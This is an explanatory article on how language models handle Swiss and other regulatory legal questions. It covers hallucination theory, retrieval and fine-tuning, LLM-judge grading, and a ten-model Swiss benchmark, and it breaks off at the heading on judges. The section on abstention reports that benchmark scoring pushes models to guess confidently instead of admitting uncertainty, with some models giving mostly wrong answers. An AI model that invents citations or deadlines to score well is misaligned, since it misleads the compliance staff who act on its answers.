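# Language models and regulatory legal work: how well they do it from memory, and what retrieval and fine-tuning add

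## What regulatory legal work is and how a language model gets at the law

Regulatory legal work means finding out which rules apply to an organisation, what those rules require, and whether the organisation complies. Banks, hospitals, universities and public bodies employ lawyers and compliance staff to do this, and much of their work is reading the rules alongside the organisation's own policies and records. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers to legal questions within seconds, and law firms, compliance departments and regulators now use them for research and for interpreting rules. Whether anyone should rely on those answers depends on how accurate they are when a general model works from its training alone, and on how much they improve when developers give the model the legal texts or train it further on them.

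Errors can easily enter a firm's compliance file, the record it keeps to show its supervisor why it acted as it did. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot for a reporting deadline, and the answer cites an article that does not exist or governs something else. The employee pastes the answer into the file, a colleague copies it into a policy, and nobody checks the statute until an examiner does. Researchers call such a statement, presented as fact but false or unsupported by the sources, a hallucination. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a model working without the rulebook may paraphrase provisions that do not exist or omit binding conditions, and that it sounds equally confident in both cases. The firm cannot excuse these errors by blaming the tool.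 The US brokerage regulator FINRA applies its rules to generative AI as to any other technology, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. Uenal (2026), in *Swiss-Bench SBP-002*, gave ten models Swiss regulatory tasks without any sources, and even the best model failed most items.

### Layers and dates

Regulatory rules come in layers. In Switzerland, Parliament passes the financial-market acts, and the Federal Council, the country's government, issues ordinances under them. The supervisor, FINMA, issues its own ordinances where an act authorises it to, and below these it publishes circulars and guidance. FINMA's ordinances are law and mostly cover technical details. According to FINMA's *Principle-based regulation*, a circular explains how FINMA interprets the law and creates no new rights or obligations. But it binds FINMA, so a bank can rely on it when planning.

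The duty to report cyberattacks shows how far one answer can spread across these layers. Article 29 of the *Financial Market Supervision Act* (2007), in droit-bilingue.ch's parallel text, requires supervised firms to "immediately report" any incident of substantial importance to supervision, but sets no deadline in hours. In Guidance 05/2020 FINMA reminded firms that this duty covers cyberattacks. After firms asked how to read that guidance, FINMA (2024) explained in Guidance 03/2024 that an initial report is due within 24 hours of discovery and a full notification within 72. Both periods run only on official bank working days, except that a "severe" attack must be reported within 24 hours whatever the day. Since April 2025 a different statute, the Information Security Act, has also required operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)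 within 24 hours and to complete the report within 14 days, according to the NCSC's *Reporting obligation*. Someone who knew only the 2007 act would correctly answer "immediately" but could not tell an incident team which deadlines apply.

Other legal systems have more layers. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) covers Korean rules on publicly funded research, which run from statute through decree, ministerial rule and administrative notice to a practitioner's manual. A single answer may have to combine an obligation from the statute, conditions from the decree and a monetary threshold from a notice.

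Regulatory legal work also depends on which version of a rule applies on a given date. On 1 January 2027 a new ordinance on bank liquidity replaces Circular 2015/2, as FINMA (2026) announced in July, and another ordinance, which FINMA published in May, replaces Circulars 2013/7 and 2019/1 on risk diversification. FINMA says both make few substantive changes. A memo that cites Circular 2015/2 will therefore be out of date from that day, even though the bank's duties will have changed little. The circular can still matter for earlier events. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, stress that the version in force when the events happened applies, subject to transitional provisions that may start parts of a new law at different times. They add that a special law, such as a consumer protection act, displaces a more general one, and that one must first settle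 the parties' legal status to know whether the special law applies.

### Three tasks

Answering a regulatory question is the most familiar task. Say a bank discovers an attack of medium severity on a Saturday morning and wants to know when its first report to FINMA is due. For an attack of this severity, FINMA's 24 hours run only on bank working days, so the bank has until the end of Monday, if Monday is a working day. If the attack were severe, the report would be due by Sunday morning. A good answer gives the deadline, the condition it depends on, and the document that contains it.

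A second task is spotting a false legal claim or citation. Suppose a draft policy gives the company 72 hours to report a data breach "under Article 24 of the Swiss data protection act". Article 24 requires notice "as soon as possible" where a breach is likely to create a high risk for the people affected, according to the law firm Lenz & Staehelin. The 72-hour deadline comes from Article 33 of the EU's data protection regulation, according to a comparison by the compliance software vendor Legiscope. The error is plausible, especially because FINMA's cyberattack guidance in Switzerland also includes a 72-hour period. Here the article is real and only its content is wrong. A fabricated citation is a reference to a provision that does not exist, or to one that exists but does not govern the matter. If a user builds the error into a question ("do the 72 hours under Article 24 include weekends?"),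 it becomes a false-premise question, and a good model first rejects the premise.

Gap analysis compares what a rule requires with what an organisation does, and lists what is missing. Firms do it routinely. FINRA's members use its annual oversight report for this purpose, as Dewan notes in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats*. A bank's incident plan, for example, might have the security team file a form with FINMA within 72 hours and hold weekend incidents over until Monday. Compared with Guidance 03/2024, the plan lacks the initial report within 24 hours, and its weekend rule fails for severe attacks. It also omits outsourcing, where the period starts as soon as the outside provider identifies the incident. This last gap is the hardest to find because the plan has no sentence about providers to check. According to *GraphCompliance* (2025), compliance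 analysis takes more than matching two texts, because a requirement may depend on definitions, exceptions and cross-references elsewhere in the rules, and the relevant facts are scattered through a description of the situation.

### Two meanings of "unassisted"

Doing this work "unassisted" can mean doing it without sources or without human review. A model working without sources answers from what it learned in training, with no documents, search or tools. Researchers call this closed-book or zero-retrieval. Uenal's test used this setting, with each question sent to the model as a bare message. Without human review, nobody competent checks the model's answer before someone acts on it.

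Most benchmarks test models without access to sources. A firm deciding whether to deploy a system must also decide how its output will be reviewed, and a benchmark score only partly helps with that decision. A model that often errs may still save time for a lawyer who checks every line, and even a system with a full legal database may err too often to use without review. Uenal warns against treating a high rank as proof that a model is suitable even for supervised use. According to a commentary on Mondaq, FINRA emphasises continued human involvement throughout its discussion of generative AI.

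The two meanings affect each other. A reviewer who receives a closed-book answer has no passage to check it against and must research the point from scratch, which uses up much of the time the model saved. If the answer includes the text of the provision, the reviewer can start by reading the provision.

### How the law gets into an answer

Every language model learns some law during general training. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including any statutes, commentaries and forum posts that happen to be in it. The training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model can't look up a statute in its weights, and they contain no reliable record of which document a statement came from or whether that document is still in force.

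Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts the law into the prompt instead. The system first splits the legal texts into passages, labels each with its document and rule number, and indexes them. Deußer and colleagues used 13,705 passages from 40 rulebook documents of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulations. When a question comes in, the system ranks the passages. Keyword search, typically with a formula called BM25, ranks passages higher when they share words with the question, especially rare words. Search by meaning, or dense retrieval, uses a smaller neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Keyword search misses paraphrases, so a question about "hackers" may never reach a rule on "cyber attacks". Dense retrieval is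 better at matching paraphrases but gives too little weight to exact rule numbers and defined terms.

Many systems therefore use both. Deußer and colleagues divide each score by the highest score for that question, then add 0.8 of the dense score to 0.2 of the keyword score. Suppose passage A is closest in meaning to the question (1.0) but shares few words with it (0.3), while passage B is slightly less close in meaning (0.9) but contains the exact rule number the user typed (1.0). A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.92, so B ranks higher. The system then inserts the top k passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Deußer and colleagues use at most ten passages. They drop those that score below 0.7 and cut the list where the score falls steeply, but always keep at least one.

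Searching legal texts by similarity can retrieve the wrong passage, because provisions in different chapters often use nearly the same words but differ in whom they cover or exempt. Linna and Linna describe two fixes, indexing each provision by the dates it was in force and ranking higher authorities above lower ones. Ju and Lee's system also follows cross-references. When a statute leaves a matter to be "prescribed by the Presidential Decree", the system fetches the decree as well as the statute.

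The usual measure of the search step is recall@k, the frequency with which the right passage is among the first k results. When a question needs several passages, recall@k is the share of them found, so finding three out of four in the first ten results gives a recall@10 of 0.75. Ju and Lee also report a stricter measure that counts a question as a success only if all the passages it needs are found. This suits compliance better, because an answer that gives the statutory duty but omits the threshold can mislead.

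Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights. Developers can do this with next-word prediction on legal text. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) reports that the Chinese legal model LuWen was trained this way on 200 GB of text, one fifth of it legal and the rest general. The general text was meant to guard against "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on one field degrades performance in others.

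Developers can also train a model on pairs of questions and answers, often written by another model. For *LegalMidm* (2026), a Korean project, researchers gave GPT-4o whole statutes and had it write questions, answers and references, then automatically checked that each cited text appeared word for word in the source. This check catches invented references, but it can't show that an answer follows from the text it cites.

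Retraining all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing power, so many projects use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains two matrices of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. A variant, QLoRA, also stores the fixed weights at lower precision, which let Deußer and colleagues adapt a model of seven billion weights on a single graphics card.

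Their training examples were meant to teach the model how to read legal passages more than the law itself. The prompt contained the right passage and three irrelevant ones in 70% of the examples, and only irrelevant passages in the other 30%. When the passages did not settle the question, the target answers included an explicit statement that they did not. Declining to answer in this way, or saying that no such provision exists, is called abstention. This kind of fine-tuning works together with retrieval.

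When a change like the one on 1 January 2027 takes effect, the operator of a retrieval system can replace the old circular in the index that day. Someone who relies on the model's weights alone, fine-tuned or not, has to wait for more training, and even then the model may still give the old citation.

### How researchers grade the answers

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) separates three causes of an apparently wrong answer: the search missed the relevant section, the model had the section but failed to use it, or the answer was graded incorrectly. Grading errors are a small risk in multiple-choice tests but a large one for open answers, because a correct open answer can be worded in many ways.

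Graders of open answers usually compare them with a reference answer that an expert has written or approved. Some use a list of criteria instead. For the Saturday attack, the list might award one point for the 24 hours, one for the bank working days and one for the exception for severe attacks. Expert time is costly, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answer against the reference or the criteria. Uenal had three models from different companies score each answer for legal accuracy, citation accuracy and completeness, and took the majority grade. Ju and Lee's judge labels each claim in an answer as a match, a partial match or no match with the reference. They compare citations separately and care most about precision, the share of the given citations that are right, because a missing citation leaves an answer incomplete while a false one can send a firm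 to the wrong rule. Deußer and colleagues use a measure that needs no reference answer. It checks whether the retrieved passages support each sentence and whether the answer covers the obligations in those passages.

Researchers check whether graders apply the same standard by computing kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If p is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). For example, if two graders each marked 80% of answers wrong at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5, which is much lower than the raw agreement. Weighted kappa, which Uenal used, counts a disagreement between "correct" and "partially correct" as less serious than one between "correct" and "incorrect".

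A high kappa shows only that the judges are consistent. Judges that all make the same mistake about Swiss law will agree with one another and still be wrong, and the main protection against that is a sound reference answer. But reference answers go out of date, as Uenal acknowledges. From January 2027, a model that cites the new ordinance will lose marks on any benchmark whose answer key still names Circular 2015/2 as current law.

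## Why exact provisions are hard to recall from memory: the theory

A model without sources can give the right article number only if it learned the number in training or guesses it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often such a model must go wrong. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Anyone who has not read about that lunch can only guess. A systematic fact, such as that 17 is less than 252,395, is different because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen that pair.

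Article numbers are arbitrary in this sense. The legislature chose to put the EU's deadline for reporting a data breach in Article 33 and to set it at 72 hours rather than 48, and neither choice follows from the idea of data protection. The same is true of monetary thresholds, commencement dates and the numbers of circulars. Much legal reasoning, by contrast, is systematic. Once a model has the rule that a 24-hour period runs only on bank working days, it can work out when a report on a Saturday attack is due, even if no training text describes such a case. Models do make reasoning errors, but Kalai and Vempala's theory does not imply that such errors are statistically inevitable.

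### The bound from facts seen once

The theory concerns base models, which have been trained to predict the next word but not yet tuned to be helpful and accurate. It starts from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate uses a random sample to judge how likely the next item is to be of a kind not yet seen. That probability is roughly the share of the sample made up of items whose kind appears exactly once. If many kinds appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed.

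A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Next-word training pushes a base model towards calibration, because if scaling some of its probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, further training tends to make that change. Suppose that 20% of the statements of some kind in fresh text would be new to the model. A calibrated model then gives about 20% of its probability for statements of that kind to ones it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so most of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

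Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". In their version, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration.

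Suppose a regulation has 200 articles, and the training text contains 300 statements that each link an article to its topic. Sixty articles are linked once, 80 are linked three times each, and 60 never appear, so s is 60/300, or 20%. A question about which article covers a topic has 199 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts one percentage point. With N at only 300, the third term subtracts about 400 points, and the formula guarantees no minimum error rate for so few facts. If the training text covers 50,000 regulations with the same pattern of statements, N is 15 million and the third term shrinks to about 3.5 points. A perfectly calibrated base model must then get at least 15.5% of the questions wrong.

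Most of those errors concern articles the training text never mentioned, since the one-offs are used only to estimate how much is missing. The figure is also an average that weights each article by how often the training text mentions it, so a compliance officer who asks mainly about obscure articles should expect more errors. If the text had mentioned each regulation 1,500 times with the same 60 one-offs, s would be 4%.

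Kalai and colleagues derive the bound from a more general link between writing answers and checking them. Any language model can be turned into a checker that accepts an answer if the model gives it more than a certain probability. This checker will misjudge some share of a test set made up of half valid answers and half random errors, and the model's error rate when writing answers is at least roughly twice that share. A base model whose probabilities don't separate real citations from invented ones will therefore also produce invented citations.

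Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That slope is half what a perfectly calibrated model would show, and these models were less well calibrated when many facts appeared only once. The direction of the effect is clear, but the formula can't reliably give a precise error rate for a commercial model.

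### How well the assumptions fit the law

The theory assumes that the training text has no errors. This favors the model, because real text contains mistakes that the model can copy. Other assumptions fit the law less well.

One condition is that wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones. Kalai and Vempala's original formula subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. With one right article and 199 wrong ones, that is about 1.5, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless for article numbers taken alone. Only the 2025 version covers them. Error rates for deadlines are even harder to bound. If only ten periods are plausible, the term 2/w is 22 percentage points, which cancels the 20% in the example. The model would still have to guess a deadline it never saw, and would be right about one time in ten.

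The theory also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that in science some unseen candidates are far more plausible than others, so a model can sometimes reach a truth that nobody wrote down. Laws also follow patterns, in that definitions usually come early, penalties usually come late, and deadlines tend to be round numbers. These patterns improve a model's guesses, but they also make wrong guesses, such as a citation that is off by one article, more believable.

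The assumption of random sampling is the hardest to apply to statutes, because legislatures publish them in full. If the official text is in the training data, every article appears with its topic at least once, even if many appear only once. A model that memorised the text perfectly would make no errors. The error rate then depends on how well a model retains something it has read once, which the bound does not determine. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as another possible cause of errors, because the weights have to encode a great deal besides references. For a law that is in the training data in full, the theory is better used to identify which provisions are at risk than to prove that a given percentage of answers will be wrong.

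The theory also predicts where a model should do well. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. By the same logic, a model should recall the EU's data protection regulation better than Saudi Arabia's data protection law, which fewer texts discuss. But repetition doesn't guarantee accurate recall. Most academic publications appear in several places, such as CVs and indexes, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

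### When the old text outnumbers the new

Kalai and Vempala assume a world that does not change. Legislatures amend laws, and repetition in the training text can then lead a model to give the old rule. Suppose the text contains 900 undated statements of an old rule and 100 of the rule that replaced it. A calibrated model will answer an undated question with the old rule about nine times in ten. No fact here appears only once, so their bound predicts no errors. FINMA's Circular 2015/2 will be an example by mid-2027, when a decade of memos will name it and only a few months' worth will name its replacement.

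A model can also miss an amendment made after its training data ended. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. Until the end of 2024, a tenant who objected to a termination had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email is enough. A model trained on earlier text will tell a tenant that a valid emailed objection is void. Prior and colleagues wrote 312 questions on amended German statutes, and models without sources did very badly on the questions about changes made after their training.

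A model's training cutoff does not explain its errors on amendments made well before that date. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 Indian contract cases early in 2026. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got every case right in two categories of long-settled doctrine, but only seven of ten on a topic that a 2018 statute had changed. Before the statute, judges had discretion over whether to order a party to perform a contract; the statute made such an order the normal remedy. John and colleagues suspect that the many earlier judgments outweigh the new rule, but they could not look inside the models to check. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, also because ten cases are few and the courts have not fully settled how the amendment applies to older contracts.

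Training a model to prefer the newest rule would not solve the problem, because earlier law still governs events that happened under it. One of Prior and colleagues' questions concerns a blood test that a police officer ordered in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful, but an amendment in August 2017 allowed police to order such tests without a judge in certain traffic cases, so a model that applies the current text gets the answer wrong.

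### Why a model guesses when it could abstain

A finished product need not give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Such a system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so the bound does not apply to it. Developers can push a model in this direction after next-word training, and their methods reduce hallucination.

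Kalai and colleagues' second argument is that the problem persists anyway because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right article. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores better on average however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining is better. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A firm that considers a false deadline nine times as bad as a correct one is good should want the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

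Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

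Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini does better, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four stronger models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. A developer who looks only at accuracy would drop the safeguard. Stating the penalty in the prompt made the models abstain more, but without the safeguard all four still scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

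Developers can resist the incentives described in this second argument. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions even though doing so lowered its accuracy. But a legal benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers rewards guessing, which is the wrong habit for compliance work because someone who gets no answer will check the statute, while someone who gets an invented article may not.

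### What the theory predicts for retrieval and fine-tuning

With retrieval, a model does not need to remember the provision. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a text in its prompt, because one can check the answer against the text and discard it if they disagree. The hard part is then finding the right provision, in the version that governs the facts. In tests on Thai law for *NitiBench+* (2026), replacing the current text with the text in force at the time improved the answers, and the gain was about three times as large for laws since repealed as for laws only amended. A system that searches only current law cannot find repealed laws.

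Retrieving the wrong document can leave the user worse off than no retrieval. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites experiments in which outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because selecting models for accuracy still favors those that answer even when the search finds nothing useful.

The theory predicts that fine-tuning will help less. One pass over a statute adds only one mention of each article, so a rare link stays rare even if the training set runs to many gigabytes. To make it common, developers have to repeat the link in different wordings, because users do not phrase their questions in the statute's words. Generated question-and-answer pairs can supply these wordings. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in the fine-tuning of a small model, false statements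 fell by about 40%. However, their facts were invented biographies, and in another family of models late repetition increased false statements while early repetition cut them by 8–10%. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on new facts first reduced hallucination and later increased it. And when a rule changes, the new text has to outweigh everything in the model's earlier training data about the old one.

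## The Swiss regulatory benchmark: ten models without access to sources

If models learn exact provisions mainly through repetition, they should do worst on rules that few texts discuss. Much of Swiss financial regulation fits this description, because the details are in circulars and guidance that few people outside the industry write about. On 20 March 2026, Uenal put 395 questions about Swiss law to ten models without access to sources. The best model answered 38.2% correctly. The ten models averaged between 6% and 9% on regulatory questions, hallucination detection and gap analysis, which are the tasks closest to a compliance department's daily work.

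Models with such scores should not do this work alone. The scores are much weaker evidence of why the models failed, and the cause determines whether retrieval or fine-tuning would help.

### The questions

Uenal drew the 395 items from a pool of about 2,000 candidates. Of these items, 178 concern financial market regulation, covering FINMA's circulars, the Banking Act, anti-money-laundering rules and the requirements for using AI in the sector. Another 169 concern federal law, including the data protection act, the Code of Obligations (which governs contracts and companies) and the relation between Swiss rules and EU ones such as the AI Act. The remaining 48 concern the requirements of the Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK in German).

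The items fall into seven tasks, including plain regulatory questions and gap analysis. Hallucination detection requires the model to spot and correct a false legal claim in a scenario, so the score doesn't measure how often the model invents things itself. Jurisdiction discrimination requires it to distinguish Swiss law from similar EU or international rules, and statutory interpretation requires it to combine several provisions. Case analysis involves applying the law to a set of facts, and legal translation covers regulatory terms in German, French and Italian.

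The benchmark has 150 items in German, 148 in French and 97 in Italian. GPT-4o translated the French and Italian items from German. Uenal then checked article numbers, official terms and meaning, and had faulty translations redone, but no independent legal translator reviewed the translations. Uenal also wrote all the reference answers from the statutes, looked for ambiguities, and revised or dropped unclear items.

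Each model answered each question once, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers usually put before a user's question). The models ran at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word. The whole exercise, including grading, cost about $65. Lawyers who use a commercial chatbot will often have web search, so the scores do not measure what a finished product can do.

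### The score

The three LLM judges were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. Each judge received the reference answer and an anonymised answer, and gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of three qualities. Legal accuracy is whether the legal statements are right. Citation accuracy is whether the cited provisions exist and are correctly attributed. Completeness is whether the answer covers the main points. A formula combined them:

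S = 0.5 × legal accuracy + 0.3 × citation accuracy + 0.2 × completeness.

An answer is correct if S is at least 0.8, partially correct if S is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and incorrect if S is below 0.5. The final grade is the majority grade.

For example, two models might be asked when the bank that discovers a medium-severity cyberattack on a Saturday morning must first report to FINMA. The first model gives the correct deadline, the end of Monday, and explains that the 24 hours run only on bank working days. It also includes the exception for severe attacks, but cites Guidance 05/2020 instead of Guidance 03/2024. A judge might give it 1 for accuracy, 0.5 for the outdated citation and 1 for completeness, so S is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85 and the answer is correct. The second model cites Guidance 03/2024 and covers every point, but counts the 24 hours through the weekend and gives Sunday morning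 as the deadline. With 0.5 for accuracy and 1 each for citation and completeness, S is 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.75, and the answer is only partially correct.

The second answer already has full marks for citation and completeness, so no answer with a legal accuracy of 0.5 can count as correct. This rule is sensible for compliance work, where a partly wrong answer about a deadline may cause someone to miss it.

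The formula penalizes some other flaws less. As the first answer shows, a slightly wrong citation lowers the score by only 0.15, so a reader may not be able to find the rule from an answer graded "correct". An answer that leaves out most of the points also passes, with exactly 0.8, if its legal accuracy and citations are perfect. Inventing a provision lowers the score more, because the judges' instructions list it as a reason to give zero for both legal accuracy and citation accuracy, which leaves at most 0.2.

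Uenal argues that lower cut-offs, such as 0.7 and 0.4, would change the share of correct answers but probably not the ranking of the models. The paper does not test this. The Sunday answer would pass at 0.7, so the percentages below depend on a cut-off that could reasonably have been different.

The benchmark also has no separate grade for abstention. An answer of "I don't know" covers none of the points in the reference answer, so it will probably be graded incorrect, the same as an answer that cites an invented article. Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring implies that a ranking based on such grades gives developers no reason to prefer the more honest model.

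### The results

The table gives the share of items that each model answered correctly, using the model names in Uenal's paper.

| Model | All 395 items | Federal law (169) | FINMA (178) | Federal audit (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38.2% | 63.9% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.4% | 62.7% | 16.3% | 10.4% |
| GLM 5 | 28.6% | 53.3% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.1% | 49.7% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
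| MiniMax M2.5 | 20.8% | 40.8% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 19.0% | 40.8% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.5% | 38.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 32.0% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 15.7% | 34.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12.9% | 26.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Mean | 23.2% | 44.2% | 8.0% | 5.4% |

Another 14.4% of Qwen 3.5 Plus's answers were marked partially correct, and 47.3% were marked incorrect. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is too small to mean much, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap (33.6% to 43.1% for Qwen and 30.9% to 40.3% for Gemini). The two models' lead over the rest is better supported. A statistical model that accounts for differences in item difficulty also put both clearly ahead of GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

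Seven of the ten models, including the top-ranked one, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. A bank that wants to run a model on its own machines might welcome this result. But Uenal warns against concluding that open-weight models are better in general, because the test included only three closed models.

Results differed far more between tasks than between models:

| Task | Subject | Items | Mean of ten models | Best model |
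|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal translation | Federal law | 30 | 72.3% | 86.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Case analysis | Federal law | 35 | 69.4% | 94.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Jurisdiction discrimination | Federal law | 58 | 39.5% | 69.0% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) |
| Statutory interpretation | Federal law | 46 | 12.6% | 30.4% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) |
| Hallucination detection | FINMA | 63 | 8.3% | 30.2% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) |
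| Regulatory questions | FINMA (56), audit (48) | 104 | 7.5% | 13.5% (Qwen and Gemini) |
| Gap analysis | FINMA | 59 | 6.4% | 16.9% (Qwen and Gemini) |

The overall score of 38.2% is therefore an average of two very different results. Qwen correctly answered 108 of the 169 federal-law items (64%), but only 43 of the 226 items (19%) on regulatory questions, hallucination detection and gap analysis. With more translation items and fewer gap analyses, Qwen would have scored much higher overall.

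Even the best results on the hard tasks are poor. On hallucination detection, Qwen fully caught and corrected 19 of 63 false claims (30.2%). With so few items, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4 fully corrected four claims and MiMo-V2-Flash none. On gap analysis, the two leading models each gave a fully adequate list of gaps in ten of 59 cases, or about one in six.

### Hard tasks or obscure law

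Uenal attributes the low FINMA scores to the models' training, since federal statutes are widely discussed, while FINMA circulars and audit standards are specialised and have little public documentation. This is consistent with the theory about facts seen only once in training. Uenal attributes the low scores on hallucination detection and gap analysis to the deep regulatory knowledge these tasks demand.

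The benchmark cannot separate these explanations because all but one of its tasks cover a single field. The hallucination-detection and gap-analysis items are all about FINMA's field, and the translation, case-analysis, jurisdiction and interpretation items are all about federal law. Only the regulatory questions cover two fields, FINMA's and federal audit, and both are specialised. The results therefore don't show how well Qwen would spot a false claim about the data protection act or translate a FINMA circular. Uenal notes this overlap between task and field for the audit items, all 48 of which are regulatory questions, and says a later version will balance the two. But the overlap affects the whole benchmark, including the two tasks for which the paper proposes remedies.

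The published tables still give some evidence on this question. Subtracting the audit items from the regulatory questions leaves the 56 plain questions on FINMA's field, of which the models answered about 9% correctly. They scored 8% on hallucination detection and 6% on gap analysis, so within FINMA's field the type of task made little difference on average. We would expect this if the models had not learned the rules, since a model that has not learned a deadline cannot state it, correct a false version of it, or detect that a firm's plan misses it. However, scores this close to zero could easily hide a real difference in difficulty between the tasks.

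Within federal law, by contrast, scores varied widely by task, from 72% on translation to 13% on statutory interpretation. Interpretation is the federal-law task most like a regulatory question, because the model has to say what provisions mean. The six weakest models averaged about 6% on both interpretation and FINMA questions, while the four strongest averaged 23% on interpretation and 14% on FINMA questions. Better-known law therefore seems to have helped the stronger models somewhat and the weaker ones hardly at all, which suggests that obscurity doesn't fully explain the low FINMA scores. The comparison is imperfect, because interpretation involves combining several provisions, which is probably harder than answering a direct question about one.

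The high average for federal law thus comes mainly from the other three tasks, and case analysis is the most doubtful of them as a measure of legal skill. Uenal describes its items as calling for binary judgments, such as whether to approve or dismiss, so random guessing would get about half of the verdicts right. GPT-oss 120B scored 77% on case analysis and 0% on statutory interpretation, so a model can evidently do well on these verdicts without being able to explain the provisions behind them. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 scored 20% and 23% on case analysis, well below chance. They either leaned towards the wrong verdict or lost marks for the law they cited. Either way, the 69% average does not show that models can advise on a real case, where nobody has reduced the problem to two options.

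Translation needs even less knowledge of what the law requires. A model can know the official French term for a data controller without knowing what a controller must do.

The uneven mix of tasks also explains why the models scored highest in Italian. They answered 32.0% of Italian items correctly, but only 21.4% of French and 19.2% of German ones, although far more text on Swiss law is probably in German. Case analysis and translation make up 31% of the Italian items and under 7% of the German ones. If each task were equally hard in every language, the mix alone would give about 32% for Italian, 24% for French and 16% for German, which is enough to explain the whole Italian lead. Uenal names the mix as the main cause and suggests that GPT-4o may also have smoothed out ambiguities when it translated the German originals.

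### The judges

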